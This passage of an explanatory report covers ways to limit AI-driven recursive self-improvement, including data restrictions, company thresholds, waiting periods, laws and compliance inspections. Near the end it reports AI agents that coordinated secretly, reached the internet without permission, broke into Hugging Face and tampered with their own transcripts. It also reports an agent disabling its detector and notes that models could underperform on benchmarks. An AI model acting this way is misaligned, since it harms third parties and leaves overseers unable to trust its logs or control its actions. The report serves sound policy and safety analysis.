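*The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* describes a different design, a question-answering system with no concept of itself. It might learn from the news that an AI project is using a certain supercomputer in Mexico without ever concluding that it is that project. Such a system couldn't set out to improve itself, but it could still answer an engineer who asked how to build a better AI system.

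A capable system might also decide against self-improvement even if nothing restricted it, as Chalmers allowed. The legal scholar Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that this makes self-improvement less likely than most models assume. This is some reason for optimism, but it leaves the decision to the AI system. A system that found a reliable way to pass its goals to its successor would have much less reason to avoid self-improvement.

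Bostrom's 2014 book discusses a broader method called "stunting", which limits a system's mental abilities or the information it can get. In his view, a system stunted too little may still find a way to make itself more intelligent, while one stunted too much is no more useful than ordinary software. He thought limits on capability could at best supplement efforts to give a system good goals.

### The overlap with ordinary programming

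Bostrom's dilemma is especially hard to avoid with AI programming, because much of it is ordinary programming and mathematics. An engineer could give AlphaEvolve's matrix problem to a system trained on nothing about language models, since the system needs only the code and a way to time it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists a more general open question, which is whether models can develop dangerous capabilities from harmless data that has passed a filter.

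Removing general programming skill as well would solve this problem but make the system much less useful. Beren mentions evidence that training on code improves general reasoning, so removing code might also make the system worse at unrelated tasks. Leaving out only AI research should weaken the system much less, because AI research makes up a tiny part of the training data.

The restriction could still be useful despite the overlap, because the work left to people could limit the pace of AI research, like the slow step in Thorstad's example. If that work made up half of AI research, the limit would be a twofold speed-up, but if it made up only 2 per cent, the limit would be fiftyfold. The restriction's effect therefore depends on how much AI research a system could do if it was excellent at programming and mathematics but ignorant of AI. Nobody has measured this, although the experiment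 with two otherwise identical models would help.

### Safety research

Safety researchers also need many of the skills used in AI programming. The agents that worked on weak-to-strong supervision had to train models, run experiments and interpret the results, which a system that knew nothing about AI programming couldn't do. A restriction that slowed safety research as much as everything else would still give people more time, but it would lose some of its benefit.

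Beren proposes building the restricted model first and checking whether it is safe. If it is, developers could give it extra, closely monitored training in safety research. They would still withhold some information, such as the exact tests they use to catch misbehaving systems. This seems sensible, but the extra training would make the model an AI researcher. Only limits on its access and its design would then keep it from taking part in recursive self-improvement.

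Ignorance can also make a model harder to control. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* raises the concern that a model may need to know about a harmful subject to refuse requests about it. A model that knew nothing about AI research might not recognise a task as part of it.

### Other people and other systems

Keeping one AI system away from AI programming doesn't stop anyone else from improving it. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* stresses, recursive improvement doesn't require a single program that rewrites itself, and Drexler's AI services would achieve it without one. A restricted system could even help pay for the research.

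The restriction is meant to keep people doing the essential work, so that they could stop, or at least notice, if progress became too fast. It therefore protects better against a system that improves itself without permission than against a company that wants to move faster. It also would not slow down a competitor that used an unrestricted system.

### The commercial cost

The companies best placed to adopt this restriction have strong reasons not to. Programming is one of the most valuable uses of AI, and a filter broad enough to exclude everything relevant to AI research would damage it. But a narrow restriction would lose few sales. If Anthropic's estimate of 0.03 per cent is roughly right, hardly any customers ask for help building frontier models.

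The greater loss would be to a company's own research. If METR is right about what sped up Anthropic's progress, a company that kept its AI systems out of AI research would lose most of that speedup. Beren thought a company could filter its data on its own, but that an agreement among all developers capable of building powerful AI would be better. The critic on Arbital expected developers to give up the faster methods only if the world became convinced that the danger was extreme.

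## Company rules and laws on AI that builds AI

Governments and companies can also restrict what developers do with an AI system without limiting what the system knows about AI programming. Ord lists five possible restrictions: careful monitoring, meaningful human control, limits on how much capabilities may rise each month, pauses when systems reach certain levels, and bans on particular approaches. A legislature could impose any of these by law, the industry could adopt them as good practice, or a single company could write them into its own policy.

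These restrictions affect the feedback loop in different ways. Monitoring doesn't slow the loop, but the other restrictions depend on it, because nobody can enforce a limit on progress without measuring progress. Human control means that people have to approve each round, so the loop can't run faster than they can review its results. A monthly limit caps how much capabilities can rise. If the cap were 10 per cent, they could only about triple in a year, however good the AI researchers became. A pause stops the loop at a chosen level until the developer meets some condition, such as better security. A ban rules out one version of the loop, such as letting a model train its successor without human review, and permits the rest.

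### Company thresholds

Anthropic has had a voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, and the current version took effect on 8 July 2026. One of its thresholds, "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", has two conditions, as Cotra explains. Anthropic must observe or expect capabilities to be improving twice as fast as the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to AI research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI automating the research rather than from more chips or other inputs.

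The policy's 2025 version had a similar threshold, which required at least enough security to stop governments from stealing a model's weights. Anthropic also expected to have to argue in writing that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing their own goals. It now also publishes regular risk reports, in which it argues that its models' risks are acceptably low.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has two levels for self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. It reaches the "Critical" level if it can fully automate AI research, or if a generation's worth of improvement takes a fifth as long as in 2024 and this pace lasts for several months. At the Critical level, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.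 Axios reported in August 2026 that the company was going to rewrite its safety rules. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a new requirement to review a model before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has one level for models that have substantially accelerated AI progress, and a higher level for models that could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. DeepMind responds to these levels with tighter security and safety reviews, which also cover large-scale use inside the company.

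These thresholds are hard to compare. Anthropic's requires a twofold speed-up, OpenAI's Critical level requires a fivefold one, and DeepMind's lower level gives no figure. A company could therefore pass Anthropic's threshold and still be far from the point where OpenAI would halt development.

### How Anthropic reached its threshold

In *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, Davidson advised AI companies to watch for early signs that AI was speeding up AI progress. They could track the pace of software progress, test whether AI systems can do hard research tasks on their own, and measure staff productivity with surveys and randomised trials. He wanted companies to have protective measures, including external oversight, ready by the time these signs appeared.

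Tests on research tasks have become less useful as models have improved. A blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic's best tests of this kind have saturated, so they can no longer show that a model falls short of a threshold. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit to the model's abilities. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model chose poor measures of success on a more open-ended task. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, were warning that the abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

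In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion of "very low" risk if it had seen only the company's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. The current threshold covers this possibility, since research can go twice as fast while people still do much of it.

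Anthropic's public risk report in August sounded more certain about the pace of progress than the private version. Brinsa adds that the company thought its private estimate of just under two was more likely too high than too low. In its review, METR suggested that calling the figure roughly two would have been more informative than calling it less than two, and considered it plausible that the July models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

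Anthropic changed its position within days on whether it had met the threshold for dramatic acceleration. In its stock-market prospectus, it first warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 5 November METR published an estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, and Cotra concluded that the company had already crossed the threshold. On 9 November Anthropic wrote that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The next day it amended the prospectus to say it had met the threshold, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the two statements can both be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

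METR's estimate doesn't settle the matter by itself. Its baseline included a slow period for Anthropic, whereas the policy compares progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI made much difference, which may be higher than METR's baseline. The estimate was also too uncertain to show whether the true figure was just above or just below two. Anthropic was sensible to let expected progress count, because a company that waits for proof may get it only after the models have been doing its research for months.

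A voluntary policy also does little to bind the company that wrote it. Anthropic decides whether it has crossed the threshold and can change it. Three new versions of the policy took effect between late April and early July 2026. By contrast, investors can sue over false statements in the prospectus. Still, Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* credits the company with publishing a lot of information, some of it alarming, that it could have withheld.

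### Waiting periods

Anthropic kept developing models after crossing its threshold, but it announced some limits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a legal speed limit to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones, and a government agency could make the wait much longer.

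Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could get longer over time.

Research continues during the 14-day wait because staff can keep using the previous model. If a new model arrived every 90 days, they would be a generation behind for 14 of those days. If one arrived every two weeks, they would always be a generation behind, and if one arrived every two days, they would be seven generations behind. The wait therefore slows research only a little at today's pace but would slow it much more during an intelligence explosion.

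In Ord's terms, a waiting period sets a minimum generation time, since no model can help build its successor until the wait is over. That would rule out growth with a vertical asymptote, but only if the wait applied to every improvement. Anthropic's waiting period applies to models that advance the frontier, so a better scaffold or a series of small updates might not trigger it.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland estimated the effect of such waits with a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. A 14-day wait that stayed in force throughout an intelligence explosion would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and the white-collar AI by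 three and a half to five months. These figures are medians of very wide ranges. Those for the longer wait also assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous.

Anthropic separately delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Lifland estimates that this postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, or perhaps slightly more, because the rest of the company's research continues and its results can go into the delayed model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both assessments can be right, since six weeks is a large part of a company's lead over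 its competitors even if it hardly changes when dangerous AI arrives.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) finds the 14-day wait almost laughable. He had earlier compared the AI race to driving towards the Grand Canyon in thick fog at 90 kilometres an hour, and thought Amodei was proposing to slow down to 50. He now puts the proposed speed at 85. He supposes for the sake of argument that the process would take six more generations of Claude, so the waits would add up to 12 weeks. His criticism is fair if the aim is to give society time to adapt, but even 14 days may teach Anthropic something about whether a company can hold back its best model from its own researchers.

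### Laws and international proposals

No law yet limits how far or how fast a company may use AI to improve AI. In their September warning to governments, Chan and colleagues reviewed existing disclosure rules, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice. They found that these rules either don't adequately cover the use of AI in a company's own research or don't specify what the company must measure.

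In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing made an early, non-binding proposal that AI systems should be unable to copy or improve themselves unless people explicitly approved and helped. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. The proposal also covered building new systems of similar or greater ability, so a company couldn't avoid the rule by having its model train a successor.

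In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to prepare for slowing automated AI research through international coordination. A report by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, breaks the letter into three claims: the companies are close to fully automating AI research, doing so would be seriously risky, and having the option to slow down is a good way to deal with the risk. The employees did not ask governments to use that option immediately.

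Chan and colleagues' first priority is for governments to see what is happening inside AI companies. Companies would report how much of their research AI does, how fast their algorithms improve, and how they divide their spending between staff, experiments and AI labour. The second priority is to develop ways of controlling the pace of progress, such as limits on how much capabilities may grow in a given period and the ability to halt particular research jobs in a data centre. They also want some automated research to take place on networks with no outside connection. The last priority is to prepare society, for example with emergency plans for job losses or a loss of control over AI. They argue that all this has to happen in advance because an intelligence explosion would move faster than normal lawmaking.

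The case for isolated networks comes partly from an incident in 2026. OpenAI had given about 1,200 AI agents cybersecurity tests that each was supposed to complete alone. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to obtain private information.

Amodei wants American legislation to include five elements: a speed limit, risk assessments, independent testing, evaluators based inside each company, and pacing of the frontier in general. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports Amodei's position that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas and that obeying the rules should not protect a company from lawsuits.

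The SAFE AI Act, a bill in the US Congress, would similarly let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, and would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). It is only a discussion draft, with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If AI progress continued at twice its old rate, those 18 months would bring as much progress as three years did before.

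British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on 30 November 2026, warning that AI might soon start improving itself without human direction. The announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, describes international commitments on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain will promote the compact during its 2027 G20 presidency.

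| Rule or proposal | What it covers | Legal status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Company thresholds | Models that greatly accelerate or automate AI research | Voluntary company policies |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Using a new frontier model to improve future ones | Voluntary experiment |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Disclosure, with no limit on self-improvement | Enacted state laws |
| Beijing statement | Self-improvement without human approval | Scientists' statement, not binding |
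| Chan and colleagues' priorities | Reporting, control of the pace, preparation | Recommendations to governments |
| Amodei's waiting period | Using a new frontier model to improve future ones for 60 to 90 days | Proposal for legislation |
| SAFE AI Act | The speed of capability growth | Discussion draft in the US Congress |
| Manchester Compact | Human oversight, disclosure and independent checks | British proposal for an international agreement |

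### When coding becomes self-improvement

Any of these rules needs a definition of what it restricts. Suppose an engineer asks a model to fix a bug in the code that loads training data. A month later the model suggests a change to the training method, and the month after that it runs a hundred experiments overnight and picks the best result. Eventually it plans the whole project and the engineer only approves it. The model's role has changed completely, but no single step clearly turns coding into self-improvement. Amodei similarly calls self-improvement a broad spectrum and notes that companies have used AI for years to filter data and speed up calculations on their chips.

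Anthropic distinguishes two main kinds of work in building a model. Engineering includes writing code and overseeing training, and research includes deciding what to try. A law that restricted the use of AI only in research would miss much of the feedback loop, because Anthropic says most progress comes from scaling something up and fixing what breaks, which is engineering.

The Beijing rule avoids this problem by requiring only that a person approve the improvement. However, a company could follow the rule by having someone approve each new model without understanding how it works. Approval would mean little unless that person had enough time and information to review the model properly.

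Anthropic's threshold is based on how quickly models improve, so a law that used it wouldn't have to define whether fixing a bug counts as self-improvement. But someone would have to separate AI's contribution from that of new staff and more chips, and Anthropic's own employees disagreed about how much AI had contributed. A limit on how fast capabilities grow, whatever the cause, would avoid this problem. It would still require an agreed measure of capability, though, and a company could meet the limit by having its models underperform on the chosen benchmarks.

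A waiting period is easier to define than most of these rules because it covers one identifiable model for a fixed number of days. Anthropic's wait applies only to research on making models more capable, so safety research can start at once, but the two are difficult to separate. In the experiments on weak-to-strong supervision, agents working on a safety problem developed better training methods that could also help make models more capable.

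### Checking compliance

Companies use their new models internally before anyone outside can see them. Brinsa considers the date a model becomes available to most of Anthropic's staff one of the most useful in METR's assessment, because some models never reach the public. An inspector who only watched product launches would miss those models and any research they had done.

Voluntary access also has limits. Anthropic could refuse METR's individual requests, and its redactions made readers rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". But if the redacted details would help other developers go faster, as Anthropic argues, publishing them could speed up the process that monitoring is meant to control.

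Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could require independent auditors or supervisors to work inside AI companies, and compare them with the resident inspectors at American nuclear power stations and the federal supervisors of banks. These inspectors could see trade secrets without publishing them. To check whether a company had observed a waiting period, for instance, they could look at records of which model did which research job.

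Those records have to be reliable. During the Hugging Face incident, the agents tried to tamper with their own transcripts, much as one of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents disabled its detector. Logs for inspectors should therefore come from systems that the AI agents can't alter.

Lifland would rather limit the computing power a company may use for AI research. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge capability or intentions. A cap that covered both experiments and the running of AI researchers would restrain the self-improvement loop even if labour could largely replace experiments, a question Whitfill and Wu could not settle with their data. But more efficient software would let a company do more research each year on the same allowance, so the cap would have to fall over time to hold back a software explosion. A company might also evade the cap by labelling research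 as ordinary customer use.

Checking other countries is even harder, because a government can't simply send inspectors into a foreign company. IFP recommends that the United States use its existing AI talks with China to prepare verification measures and write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth. Chan and colleagues want governments to develop verification tools before they need them, so that countries could agree to slow down without fearing that others would secretly continue.

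### Competition between companies and countries

A company that restricts itself may fall behind one that doesn't. Amodei's answer is a "Race to the Top". When new employees say they joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he tells them to let the companies they turned down know, and he says those companies then usually become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this effect but objects that it works well only if Anthropic stays near the front, which encourages everyone else to race towards superintelligence too. This persuasion probably works best for practices that require little sacrifice, such as publishing a risk report. A company gives up much more by holding back its best model, and the sacrifice grows as AI does more of the research.

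A U.S. law could impose the same waiting period on every American company, but not on Chinese ones. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. By Lifland's figures, even a 90-day waiting period would delay the most important milestones by at most about five months, so the United States could adopt one alone and probably keep its lead.

Lifland thinks this is far too little. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. A lead of 6 to 12 months couldn't cover that, so it would require an agreement with China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable,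 because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first and believes that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Their disagreement is therefore mostly about how long safety research needs. Rules within one country could provide a few extra months, but if the research needs years, company policies and national laws can do little more than allow time for negotiation.

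Chan and colleagues also worry that a country might threaten or attack a rival it thought was about to start an intelligence explosion, to avoid falling permanently behind. They recommend that governments share information about incidents and rehearse such a crisis in war games. The White House has agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which is a modest start, since reporting an incident doesn't commit either country to slowing down.

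### The cost of delay

Slowing AI research also delays any benefits of better AI. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could bring forward medical cures and other technologies by years or even decades. A delay of a few months could matter a great deal to someone with a fatal disease.

The benefit lost to delay depends on the rule. Lifland estimates that a 60 to 90 day wait would delay AI that can do most white-collar work by up to about five months, while the slowdown he favours would take years. Neither needs to stop doctors and scientists from using existing models. A waiting period like Amodei's restricts only the use of a new model to improve AI, so a hospital could use the model on the day of its release. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could also direct computing power and prizes towards neglected diseases, which might recover some of the lost benefit.

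Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed law on AI research might let a government slow down every company except one it favoured. That company could then pull far ahead while its competitors obeyed the limit, creating the concentration of power that the law was meant to prevent.
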